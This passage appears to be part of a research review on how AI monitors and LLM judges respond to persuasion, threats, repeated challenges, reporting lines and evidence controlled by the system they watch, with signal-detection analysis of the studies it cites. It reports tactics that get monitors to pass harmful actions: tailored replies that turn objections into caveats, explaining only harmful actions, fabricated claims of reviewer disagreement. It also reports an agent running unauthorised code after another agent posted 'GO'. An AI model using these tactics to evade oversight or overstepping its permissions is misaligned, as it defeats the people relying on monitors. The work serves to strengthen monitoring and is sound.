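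### From granting requests to judging conduct

The Wharton studies measure whether a model does what its user asks. Developers train models to help users, so a persuasive cue in these studies encourages behavior that training already encourages. A monitor, by contrast, judges a third party's conduct on its operator's behalf. Approving a harmful action does not satisfy the operator's request, so a monitor should have less reason to give in to persuasion.

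Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested a similar difference. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed each model a conflicting answer, with reasoning, that another model had written. They presented it either as the user's reply or side by side with the model's original answer, asking the model to judge which was more accurate. On average, models adopted the conflicting answer 56.1% of the time when it came from the user and 43.6% of the time when they were judging. When their original answer was correct, they abandoned it 45% of the time in reply to the user and 31% of the time when judging.

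Acting as a judge therefore helps, but a wrong argument still changes many correct answers. The one exception was GPT-4o mini, the model in the first Wharton study, which adopted the conflicting answer more often as a judge than in conversation. A developer therefore cannot assume that every model is more resistant as a judge.

Monitors may also have instructions to be suspicious. When Vijjini and colleagues told GPT-5 not to let status influence it, persuasion succeeded less than 2% of the time, down from 16% to 18%, whatever the persuader's rank. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, changed much less, and persuaders kept most of the advantage that rank gave them. So instructions may protect a monitor built on a strong model much better than one built on a weak model.

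However, GPT-5 in effect stopped accepting arguments from anyone, including some that may have been good. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) states the general problem, which is that a model becomes less open to correction as it becomes more resistant to pressure. A monitor that ignores every explanation, including honest ones, would raise more false alarms.

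The Wharton studies cannot show whether persuasion would lower a monitor's sensitivity or only raise its threshold, because they include only requests that a model should refuse, with no harmless ones for comparison.

A monitor's miss rate would not necessarily rise by 16 points, because the researchers chose substances on which the models were already undecided, where a small push changes many answers. The rise from 35.3% to 51.3% is a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations on the bell curve used in signal detection theory. An equal shift would raise a monitor's miss rate from 10% to about 19%, or from 1% to about 3%. These figures only illustrate the scale, and experiments on judges are a better guide to the actual size.

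Of the seven principles, commitment seems most likely to affect monitors. A monitor that follows a long session may already have approved a series of similar actions, much like a model that has agreed to a smaller request. Authority could matter when a record contains a claim that someone senior approved an action, because the monitor often cannot check that claim. Liking had one of the smallest effects even in direct conversation, and praise is less likely to work on a monitor that never reads the agent's explanations, such as the one in Claude Code.

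## The case that independence comes from the arrangement around the monitor

If a monitor's independence depends on who chooses it, what it sees and who may reply to it, the same reviewer may be honest under one set of rules and useless under another. The best evidence for this comes from human auditors in India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm measured air and water pollution in three seasons and reported to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around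 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities to new rules for two years.

| | Old rules | New rules |
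|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it agreed with the auditor | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of readings unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |

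The repeat measurements, called backchecks, usually took place within a couple of weeks of the audit. Near the end of the study, the researchers also ran backchecks at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the backchecks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks. The auditors were apparently making up numbers that would not attract attention.

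Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Better auditors did not simply replace worse ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was less likely to report a plant as compliant under the new rules. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the backcheck from each firm's reading, gave a result in the same direction but was too imprecise to be conclusive by itself.

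Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of plants within the limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. The regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its power for slightly exceeding the limit, but often did so when a reading was more than ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore changed plants' behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

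Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms together, so they could not measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution did jump when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Random assignment would probably have achieved little if auditors had still been paid too little to do the measurements, and higher pay would probably have achieved little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. The study lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the backchecks might have begun colluding with the auditors.

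### Who the monitor answers to

Money can't corrupt an AI monitor as it did Gujarat's auditors, but at AI companies the developer of the agents often chooses the monitor that watches them. A developer comparing several monitors may prefer the one that interrupts work least, since users notice false alarms more readily than misses. Over several updates, such choices would favour lenient monitors even if no individual monitor responded to incentives. Training could also bias a monitor, as pay biased the auditors. If a developer trains a monitor on complaints from people whose work it blocked, the training rewards leniency.

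*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested whether an AI adviser's stated place in an organisation can bias its judgement. Eight models were asked whether a fictional company should cut spending on research or marketing. A cut would raise short-term profit but reduce the company's long-term value. Two sentences in the instructions stated whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. The models also saw that the chief executive would earn a $250,000 bonus if profit reached a target. In some versions, the company was already on course to reach the target, and in others it was slightly short.

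When the company was short of the target, models reporting to the chief executive raised their recommended cuts by 8.1 percentage points of the budget, while those reporting to the external auditor raised theirs by 4.3 points. The reporting line therefore added 3.8 points, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.065). When So and Imas compared the chief executive's models with the board's and auditor's combined, the difference was 4.2 points and met that standard. They found no sign of the effect for a purchase that would not have changed the profit figure.

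The effect is small. Five of the eight models recommended significantly larger cuts when the chief executive's bonus was at stake, while the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not. Most of the eight were small or old by the standards of late 2026. But every model had instructions to be objective, and nobody asked any of them to help the chief executive. A monitor told that it works for the team whose agent it reviews might also favor that team.

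### When the monitored system can reply

*Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2026 experiment from the blog Strange Loop Canon, tested whether a monitored system could talk a monitor out of an objection. It argues that "audit independence is not a property of the model" but of the system around it. On this account, a model can be compromised by its context, including which facts it receives and how they are summarised.

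The experiment used 150 borderline cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and what developers disclose about a model before release. In every case, the monitored system had some evidence for its decision, but not enough to meet a requirement of the policy. The procedure had up to four steps:

1. The monitored system submitted its decision and evidence.
2. The monitor gave a first verdict in private.
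3. In most versions, the monitored system replied.
4. The monitor gave a final verdict.

In one case, a system tried to certify a model for release. The model scored high enough overall but performed poorly on support for small businesses. The policy counted such a weakness against certification unless the developer had disclosed it or had an approved fix. The monitor correctly objected. The system then admitted that its evidence did not prove its strongest claim, but suggested certifying the model anyway, with the weakness disclosed and left for follow-up testing. The monitor changed its verdict to compliant.

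The main measure was false compliance caused by persuasion. A case counted if the monitor first objected, the system added no new evidence, and the monitor then judged the system compliant, with or without caveats. This happened in 12% of cases. The rate fell to 4% when the monitor was reminded to stay independent and not to accept confidence, urgency or polish in place of evidence. When the system could not reply, none of the 25 cases showed false compliance.

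The monitors usually noticed the missing evidence, but when they failed, they turned the missing requirement into a caveat, which sounded careful but in practice gave permission. The paper calls this "caveat laundering". With the reminder in place, all the remaining failures concerned model disclosures, especially where the monitored system could read the monitor's full reasoning. A system with that access can see which point is still open and address its reply to it.

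### How much the comparison proves

Zero failures in 25 cases does not mean that failures never happen without a reply. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 25 independent cases is (1 − p)²⁵. The highest rate that would still give this result at least 5% of the time is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

The true rate without a reply could therefore be as high as about 11%, which is close to the 12% with one.

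The 12% is uncertain too, and the post does not give the number of cases behind it. Suppose it was 6 out of 50. If replies made no difference, all six failures would still be in the group with replies about 8% of the time. If it was 3 out of 25, all three would be in that group about 12% of the time. The benefit of the reminder is no more certain. With 50 cases in each group, failures would have fallen from six to two, and chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about 13% of the time. The results suggest that replies are risky and that reminders help, but a larger experiment could overturn either finding.

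The comparison also does not show what about the reply changed verdicts. A neutral message before the final verdict might also have changed some of them, and a control group that received one would have shown how many.

### The value of a right of reply

Removing the right of reply would also remove a way to correct the monitor's mistakes. A monitor might overlook a document or misread a policy, and the monitored system may be the only party with the information to correct the error. The experiment could not detect this benefit because every case lacked the required evidence, so changing a verdict to "compliant" was always wrong. A monitor that objected to everything would have had a perfect score. Measuring the value of replies requires cases in which the monitor's first objection is mistaken.

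The author accepts the objection and argues that a sensible system should allow correction and clarification while separating evidence from rhetoric. The author thinks a rule that only new evidence may lift a monitor's objection would be too strict, since a good argument can show that existing facts mean something different. The reminder in the experiment likewise included an instruction to accept legitimate clarification.

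In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) measured how reading other agents' conclusions helps and harms an auditor. Six agents handled successive steps in a simulated supply chain, such as manufacture, inspection and shipping. Arslan introduced a fault at one step, and an AI auditor had to work out which step it was. The auditor read the agents' reports, which described what they had seen and could also name the step they suspected.

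When none of the GPT-4.1 Mini agents had suspected the right step, the auditor found the source of the fault only 4.1% of the time. It succeeded 60.3% of the time when it read the original documents instead. Arslan then deleted only the clause in each report that named a suspected step, and the auditor's accuracy in these cases rose to 45.2%. When an agent had suspected the right step, however, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%.

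Deleting the clause therefore raised accuracy by 41.2 points when the agents were wrong and lowered it by 14.7 points when they were right. It improves overall accuracy only if the agents are wrong more than about 26% of the time, since 14.7 ÷ (14.7 + 41.2) ≈ 0.26. In a second test, on software delivery, the gain was larger, with no clear loss. Two stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, also did better without the clause when the agents were wrong.

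Arslan's agents were mistaken but had no reason to mislead anyone. A system defending its own conduct is more likely to be wrong in its own favour, which strengthens the case for withholding its conclusions from the auditor. The auditor can still read the system's observations.

How a reply reaches the monitor also matters. Kim and Khashabi found an advantage in judging two answers side by side. They also found that detailed reasoning made models more likely to give way, even when its conclusion was wrong, and that casual feedback swayed them more than formal criticism did. A developer could still let the system reply to an objection, but have a fresh monitor read the objection and the reply together instead of letting the system argue with the monitor that objected.

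### Evidence from an interested party

Even if the monitored system cannot reply to the monitor, it may control the evidence the monitor sees. In *Persuaded, Not Informed*, from the research arm of the company AmpUp, Balakavi (2026) examined 31 sales deals that did not meet the customer's budget or deadline, although the salesperson had told the customer that they did. One model that read only the sales call transcript approved 29. Seven models from four companies each approved between 87% and 97% of the deals, and neither greater size nor explicit reasoning made them resistant.

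The problem was partly that the transcripts did not include the company's price list or installation policy, but supplying these records did not solve it. In a test on 100 sales leads, GPT-4o mini found more of the real problems once it had the records, but it also reported many that did not exist, and the share of leads it assessed entirely correctly fell from 41% to 18%. When the model only extracted the facts and ordinary code checked them against the records, the share rose to 85%. Claude Sonnet 5 gained much less from the code, scoring 76% without it and 80% with it. Like the rule engine for payment records, such code works only where an exact rule exists.

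Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an audit's independence instead of classifying the audit as independent or not. They give separate scores from 0 to 3 for who controls the auditor, how little technology it shares with the audited system, and how hard it would be for anyone to falsify the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. An auditor appointed by a regulator would therefore get a 0 if it ran on the same model as the system it audited, or if it relied on that system's account of events.

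The score for shared technology reflects a limit on what extra monitors can add. If n monitors make mistakes with a correlation of ρ between any two of them, they are worth only this many independent monitors:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between monitors is 0.5, no number of them is equivalent to more than two independent monitors. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine LLM judges from seven model families that was equivalent to about two independent votes, so buying monitors from different companies may add less independence than it seems to.

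They also calculate that an internal team using a second agent from the same model family, and relying on the provider's logs, would find and report only 5.9% of the missed faults that it could in principle detect. For illustration, they assume that 90% of the auditor's misses are shared with the audited agent, so the auditor catches about one fault in ten, and that the team reports 60% of what it catches.

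### Where the choice of model still matters

If independence came only from the arrangement, different models under the same rules should behave alike. Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, tested nine current models as assistants to a financial auditor. Each model estimated an account balance, such as an allowance for unpaid debts, from a file in which the evidence supported one figure. The partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of the auditor, or the client's finance chief then disputed the estimate without offering evidence or reasons. In the control condition, the model was only asked to confirm or revise its estimate.

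The client's finance chief asked the models to lower the estimate, which would have made the client's profits look better, and they complied in only 2 of 371 trials. This seems to conflict with the 12% in Strange Loop Canon's experiment, but the tasks were different. Wang's challengers gave no argument, and the evidence in the file clearly supported one answer. In the other experiment, the question was unsettled and the monitored systems could tailor their replies to it. Models may resist a bare demand but still give way to a tailored explanation.

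The audit partner had more influence, but mostly over certain models. When the partner asked for a lower estimate, six models from OpenAI and Anthropic complied in about 2% of trials. Google's Gemma 4 31B complied in all 38 trials, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B in 43 of 48. Every model received the same instructions, file and challenge, so the difference came from the models.

Yet Gemma never lowered its estimate for the client's finance chief. Its independence depended on who was allowed to challenge it, as the view predicts, but a rule about who could challenge them would have made little difference to most of the other models. A company that keeps its procedures but switches to a cheaper monitor could therefore lose independence without noticing, so Wang recommends testing how each model responds to pressure before deploying it.

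## Whether persuasion, argument and threats change a verdict

A model may keep its verdict when simply told to change it but change it after a tailored reply, so monitors need to be tested under several kinds of pressure. Researchers have tried flattery, plausible explanations, bad advice, threats and repeated challenges, mostly on LLM judges. The effects range from no measurable change to the reversal of most verdicts.

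### Flattery in mathematics grading

A mathematical solution is right or wrong whatever its author says about it, so persuasive remarks should not affect its grade. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 14 LLM judges grade wrong solutions from 0 to 5. The questions came from six benchmarks ranging from school arithmetic to university-level problems, and GPT-4o wrote the solutions with deliberate mistakes. The researchers then added persuasive remarks without changing the mathematics. Some of these remarks flattered the judge, asked for pity or mentioned the author's hard work. Others appealed to expert approval, majority opinion, the judge's past decisions or its role as a logical grader.

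The largest increase was 8%, which took one judge's average score on one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19. Most increases were much smaller. In the detailed results for four of the judges, flattery raised scores by about 0.4% on average, and pleas for pity lowered them by about 1%. Appeals to the judge's past decisions raised scores the most, by about 3.2%. The Wharton persuasion experiments had a similar pattern, with a large effect for commitment and a small one for liking.

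These averages cover every combination of judge and benchmark, whereas Hwang and colleagues averaged only those in which the score rose, which makes every appeal look effective. The difference matters most for GPT-4o. Persuasion raised its scores in 14 of 42 combinations of appeal and benchmark and lowered them in the other 28, for an average fall of about 0.7%. Claims of majority support lowered its scores on all six benchmarks, so GPT-4o may have treated some of the appeals as a warning sign. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), models played jurors, and a defendant's emotional statement could likewise help or harm the defence.

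The models' failure to catch mistakes was a bigger problem than their susceptibility to persuasion. Without any persuasion, GPT-4o gave the wrong solutions between 2.6 and 3.3 points out of 5, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them about 4. Some of those points are fair partial credit for sound reasoning with one error, but they far exceed what any persuasive appeal added.

Hwang and colleagues tried two countermeasures on one fairly small judge, Qwen 2.5 14B. Telling it to ignore persuasion weakened some appeals but did little against others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make it more susceptible, because it used the persuasive remark in its reasoning to justify a higher score. Larger judges were not reliably more resistant, although all 14 judges tested are old by the standards of late 2026.

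Every solution was wrong, so this experiment, like the Wharton ones, cannot distinguish a change in threshold from a loss of sensitivity. Doing so would require a test that also includes correct solutions.

### Why an ordinary explanation is enough

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, ran such a test on 14 judges that read images as well as text. Each judge saw an image, such as a medical scan or a chart, with a question about it and a proposed answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. Of the 180 answers, 96 were wrong and 84 were right. The researchers changed only the explanation that came with each answer.

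One kind of explanation was a plain justification of the answer, and another was the step-by-step reasoning that a model had written while answering. For the deliberately persuasive kind, a model rewrote that reasoning with each of 41 persuasion techniques. If accepting a wrong answer counts as a miss and rejecting a right one as a false alarm, the average results were:

| Explanation | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
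|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 70.3% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 70.1% | 12.6% |

Deliberate persuasion misled the judges no more than a plain justification did. Three language models rated how much rhetoric each technique added, and their ratings did not correlate with how far the technique misled the judges. Rhetoric seems to make little difference once the judge has a plausible reason to accept the answer.

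Explanations led the judges to accept more wrong answers and reject fewer right ones, by similar amounts, which suggests that their threshold for accepting an answer changed. Cai and colleagues found that this threshold moved towards acceptance by 0.39 to 0.45 standard deviations on average, with no clear change in the judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because the judges also accepted more right answers. A developer who tracked only accuracy would hardly have noticed that the judges were catching far fewer mistakes.

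A shift of 0.39 standard deviations is about as large as the one in the 2026 Wharton study. Either shift would raise a good monitor's miss rate from 10% to about 19%. If every case came with an explanation, the developer could reverse the effect by lowering the threshold.

However, a monitored system may be able to choose when to explain itself. Suppose the same monitor has a 1% false alarm rate and the system explains only its harmful actions. The miss rate then rises to 19% while the false alarm rate stays at 1%, and d′ drops from 3.6 to 3.2. Lowering the threshold would now recover the lost detections but would also cause more false alarms. A monitor that is equally lenient toward all explanations can therefore become worse at telling harmful cases from harmless ones because of who offers explanations and when.

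The judges in this experiment were weak, so the figures may not apply to stronger ones. Their d′ without explanations works out to only about 0.5, because the researchers chose hard questions and ran the judges with as little reasoning as each company allowed. Cai and colleagues also tested 70 easy questions, using wrong answers that a model had written deliberately. The judges could answer 93.2% of these questions correctly themselves. Knowing the right answer reduced the effect of persuasive explanations, but they still lowered the share of wrong answers the judges rejected to 77%, from 84% with no explanation.

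Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna became more accepting on a second set of questions. Detection fell by about 20 points on average for the open models, much more than for the closed ones. A developer who replaces a closed model with a cheaper open one might get a monitor that is easier to persuade.

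In one control condition, generic filler that sounded like an explanation made the judges slightly stricter. In another, an explanation borrowed from a different question made them much stricter, and they rejected 30.7 percentage points more of the right answers. The judges were evidently reading the explanations and noticing whether they supported the answer, but they often failed to check whether the image supported the explanation. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object that a wrong answer named, judges rejected fewer wrong answers than with an explanation alone.

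Short instructions gave uneven protection. When ten of the judges faced persuasion, telling them to be conservative about accepting answers raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25% compared with no such instruction, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it by 13%. But the instruction to be conservative raised one judge's rejection rate by 22.7 points and lowered another's by one point. Such an instruction also mostly moves the threshold for accepting answers back, so it has the same limits as resetting the threshold by hand.

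These results support Anthropic's decision not to show its Claude Code monitor the agent's explanations. *Persuasion Attacks Can Decrease Effectiveness of CoT Monitoring* reports that agents can persuade monitors to approve actions that the monitors' policies forbid.

### Agents that take bad advice

A model may fail to resist a bad argument because it cannot see what is wrong with it, or because it never looks. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tried to tell these apart. They gave six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, three kinds of task:

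- **Web navigation.** The agent followed links between websites to find a safe download and had to avoid pages with malware.
- **Online shopping.** It chose the best of four listings, one of which was a scam.
- **Code review.** It chose one of four proposed changes to a program. Only one fixed a security flaw, and the others left it in place or added new ones.

The material for the first two came from real websites and listings. On their own, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time. The researchers then added an adviser, played by GPT-5, that had access to the best choice. The success rate rose to about 91% when they told the adviser to help and fell to about 31% when they told it to mislead. Agents that were good at the tasks were not noticeably better at resisting bad advice.

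The researchers also asked each model to rate the recommended action from −1 (directly against the goal) to 1 (ideal). Bad advice averaged −0.47 and good advice 0.54. The models could apparently tell good advice from bad when asked, but they often acted on the bad advice anyway. Robinson and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings has taught models to trust whoever is speaking to them.

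They tried two remedies. One was a warning that the advice might be manipulative. The other, which they call a vigilance harness, splits the decision into separate queries so that the advice cannot influence the agent's own reasoning. One query extracts the action the adviser recommends, another rates that action without seeing the adviser's argument, and a third picks the best action without seeing the advice. If the recommended action differs from the one the third query picks, the agent follows the adviser only when its trust in the adviser exceeds an estimate of its own ability at the task.

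| | With bad advice | With good advice |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

These success rates are approximate because they combine the reported averages. With the harness, the agents did about as well as they had without an adviser, whether the advice was good or bad. The harness protected them largely by making them ignore the adviser.

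The formula for trust shows why. Trust starts at 0.5, and after a first positive rating of v it becomes:

trust = 0.5 + 0.25v²

A typical piece of good advice, rated 0.54, raises trust only to about 0.57. An agent with an estimated ability of 0.7 would still keep its own choice and follow the adviser only if the rating were above about 0.89. The shopping and code tasks involve a single decision, so trust cannot build up. A different starting value or a larger step would let through more good advice, but also more bad advice.

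Compared with no remedy, the harness gained 36.4 points when the advice was bad and lost 17.2 when it was good. It is therefore worth using if more than about 32% of the advice is bad. The threshold for the simple warning is about 46%. All these numbers are rough because there were only 24 tasks.

An agent told to complete a task has more reason to accept help than a monitor does. But the gap between how the models rated the advice and what they did with it suggests that a monitor able to recognise a bad excuse might still pass the action, because its instructions did not make it assess the excuse separately.

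### Threats and tips

In experiments, threats have had much less effect than explanations. In *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the popular belief that threats or bribes improve a model's performance. They gave five models nine versions of a prompt, with 25 attempts at each of 198 doctoral-level science questions and 100 engineering questions. One version was plain, while others threatened to punch the model, report it to human resources or shut it down, or offered it as much as a trillion dollars.

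None of the threats or tips reliably changed the models' average accuracy. Most of the significant differences came from two older Gemini models. The shutdown threat, written as an email, lowered their scores because they sometimes replied to it instead of answering the question. A story about a mother with cancer raised the score of one of the two by almost 10 points on the engineering questions but had no comparable effect elsewhere.

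Accuracy on individual questions rose by as much as 36 percentage points or fell by as much as 35, and Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which questions would change. Much of this variation could be noise. If a model gets a question right half the time, comparing 25 attempts with another 25 will show a gap of 36 points or more by chance in over 1% of cases, and the researchers made thousands of such comparisons.

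The experiment's threats also differed from those an inspector might face, because they were for a correct answer, which the model was already supposed to give. Someone who threatens an inspector wants a particular answer, usually "pass". Such a threat could raise a monitor's threshold for flagging without affecting its accuracy on science questions.

Cai and colleagues included threats among the 41 persuasion techniques they tested. Judges failed to reject wrong answers 15.2 percentage points more often when the answers came with threatening explanations than when they came with no explanation. That was the largest effect of any technique, but it was only 2.5 points larger than the effect of a plain justification, and the threatening explanations also contained plausible reasoning. The most effective techniques also varied so much between judges that the ranking may mean little. The threats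 themselves probably added little, if anything.

There is some support for the claim that threats have little effect on models. The evidence is thin, though, because these experiments did not threaten a monitor with consequences for raising an alarm. A detailed warning that a false alarm would shut down a hospital's computers might also work better than a threat to punch the model, because the warning could be true and would then give the monitor a legitimate reason to hold back.

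Pressure can also work without any threat. Robinson and colleagues describe an exchange between two agents in the Hugging Face incident. In its written reasoning, one agent had ruled out attacking real systems. The other then posted "GO" on their shared message board, with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the post as permission and ran code that nobody had authorised.

### Disagreement after a verdict

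Kim and Khashabi found that models often give in to a user who insists on a different answer, even without a reason. The eight models they tested switched to a conflicting answer more often when a user argued back with full reasoning than when the models judged the two answers side by side. When the user casually stated what the answer should be and gave no reason, the models switched 84.5% of the time. They switched only 24.1% of the time when a formal prompt asked them to assess the same bare answer.

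Switching is good when the original answer was wrong and bad when it was right. If a corrected mistake counts as a hit and an abandoned right answer as a false alarm, each condition has a d′:

| How the model met the other answer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, as a judge | 55.7% | 31.1% | 0.6 |
| Formal rebuttal with full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | 0.5 |
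| Formal rebuttal with the answer only | 31.7% | 16.4% | 0.5 |
| "Are you sure?" and the answer | 64.5% | 42.5% | 0.6 |
| Casual assertion of the answer | 92.9% | 75.7% | 0.8 |

The d′ values are rough because they pool eight models, but they are all low and fairly close together. The rows differ mainly in how willing the models were to switch, which depended much more on the tone of the challenge than on any reasoning in it. Compared with side-by-side judging, the casual assertion moved the threshold for switching by about 1.3 standard deviations, roughly three times as far as the explanations moved Cai's judges.

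Kim and Khashabi did find that the quality of the reasoning made some difference. In a sample of 319 disputes over full rebuttals, they had another model score both sides' arguments on a 25-point scale. On average, the rebuttals scored 0.9 points higher than the models' original arguments when the models switched, and 2.6 points lower when they held firm.

More recent models still change their verdicts under pressure. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on judging tasks such as whether a reply is unsafe or a text is toxic. When the researchers repeated a question with trivial changes, 2% to 9% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. The table gives the share of two-way verdicts, such as "safe" or "unsafe", that changed after each kind of challenge.

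| Kind of challenge | After one challenge | After ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14% | 27% |
| A counterargument | 19% | 24% |
| A claim of expert authority | 22% | 26% |
| A false claim that other reviewers disagree | 32% | 44% |
| Arguments that another model adapts to the judge's replies | 31% | 55% |

Repeating the same challenge soon lost most of its effect, while adapted arguments kept changing verdicts through all ten turns. This suggests that limiting how many times a monitored system may reply would help most against one that adapts its arguments.

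The Meta researchers chose borderline cases, which inflates the figures. In an ordinary sample from one of their datasets, the share of verdicts changed by fixed challenges was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, although adapted arguments worked about as well as they had on the borderline cases. The best predictor of which verdicts would change was whether the nine models had initially agreed on the case. The researchers did not test people in the same way, so the results do not show whether human reviewers would have changed their verdicts less often.

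When pressure changed the judges' two-way verdicts, it more often made them stricter, such as from "safe" to "unsafe", but when it changed their ratings on a five-point scale, it more often made them more permissive. A developer who tests whether pressure sways a monitor therefore needs to count new false alarms as well as new misses.

Reasoning may help judges resist pressure to change their verdicts. In *Jagged Judges*, the three judges that ran with reasoning switched on kept more of their verdicts than any of the others. They came from only two companies, so other differences could be responsible, but Grok 4.1 was tested both ways and kept 81% of its verdicts with reasoning and 65% without. Hwang and colleagues found the opposite when they asked Qwen 2.5 to write out its steps, perhaps because prompting a small model to show its work is different from training a model to reason.

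A monitor's consistency and stated confidence don't reliably predict how it will respond to a challenge. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose the better of two answers. The models always stated a confidence of at least 70 out of 100 in their original choices. They changed 1% of these choices when asked the same question again and none when asked neutrally to reconsider. They changed 49% when someone argued for the answer they had rejected, and 74% when that person cited outside experts.

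In a second version of the experiment, the researchers picked the answer the challenger would argue for without regard to the model's choice, so the challenger often agreed with the model. The models changed 19.4% of their choices. Yet the challenger's answer won no more often than after a neutral request to reconsider, so the models must have moved away from it about as often as towards it. When they moved away, they seem to have treated the challenge as a sign that something was wrong with their choice, even though the challenger was arguing for it.

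A monitor's explanation of its verdict may not reveal such influences. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges preferred answers labeled as coming from an expert, and favored human sources over language models. They almost never mentioned the label in their written reasons, so a developer who audited those reasons would conclude that the judges had assessed only the content.

### When giving way is good judgement

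Changing a verdict can be right. Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that courts must hear both sides, which would be pointless if no argument could change a judge's mind. A good judge has to be open to persuasion without simply siding with the more skilled advocate.

One study tested 20 model set-ups as judges on 15 real cases that had divided appeal courts in the United States, England and Ireland. Four models, three of which also served as judges, wrote arguments for each side. Every advocate argued both sides of every case, so an advocate could win more than half the time only because of its arguments, not the merits of the cases. By this measure, all the judges could be persuaded. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. Giving all the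 advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments hardly changed these results, which suggests that presentation mattered as well as content.

GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, one of the smallest models, was the judge least swayed by the strongest advocate, but this may not be a strength. Suttle and Lillis found signs that some judges seemed resistant because they could not tell strong arguments from weak ones and decided on irrelevant grounds, such as the order of the arguments. Such a model would score well on a test that only counts how often a monitor changes its verdict.

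In Dutta and Moharir's first experiment, human raters had also compared most of the answers. The models abandoned 54% of the choices that the raters thought wrong and 45% of those that they thought right, which is slightly better than abandoning choices at random. But the raters thought 68% of the original choices were right, so 64% of the changes were for the worse. The more accurate a monitor's first verdicts are, the more selective it has to be about changing them if argument is to improve its accuracy.

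Probability theory gives a standard for how far a message should move a monitor:

odds of harm after the message = odds before × P(message | harmful) / P(message | harmless)

Suppose a monitor assigns a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) to an action being harmful. The agent then points to a message in which the user gave permission. If 90% of harmless agents could point to such a message but only 10% of harmful ones could, the odds of harm fall to 1 to 36, or about 3%, and the monitor is right to become more lenient. If the agent instead offers only a fluent explanation that harmful and harmless agents could write equally well, the chance of harm is still 20%, and any change in the verdict is a mistake.

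By this standard, a crude threat should never make a monitor more lenient. If harmful agents are more likely to make threats, a threat should increase suspicion. The same goes for flattery, and GPT-4o's lower marks for some persuasive solutions may also have been sensible. Threats and flattery seem to have the weakest effects in practice, so the claim that machines resist charm and intimidation is most plausible here.

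Social pressure is more difficult because it sometimes contains information. A monitor should reconsider if three independent reviewers really disagree with it, but the monitored system's claim that they do is almost no evidence, since the system could easily make it up. The judges in the Meta experiment could not check whether the other reviewers existed, and a third of their two-way verdicts changed after one such claim. They would have needed either access to the reviewers' actual verdicts or an instruction to disregard claims they could not confirm.

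Plausible reasons are the hardest for a monitor to handle, because honest agents give them too and it cannot simply dismiss them. But a monitor that accepts any reason that fits the action will behave like Cai's judges, which could tell whether an explanation matched the answer but often not whether the image supported it. How much weight a monitor should give an agent's reasons therefore depends on how much it can check. The Claude Code monitor can read what the user wrote but not the agent's account of what the user wanted.

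## Whether monitors tire over long transcripts

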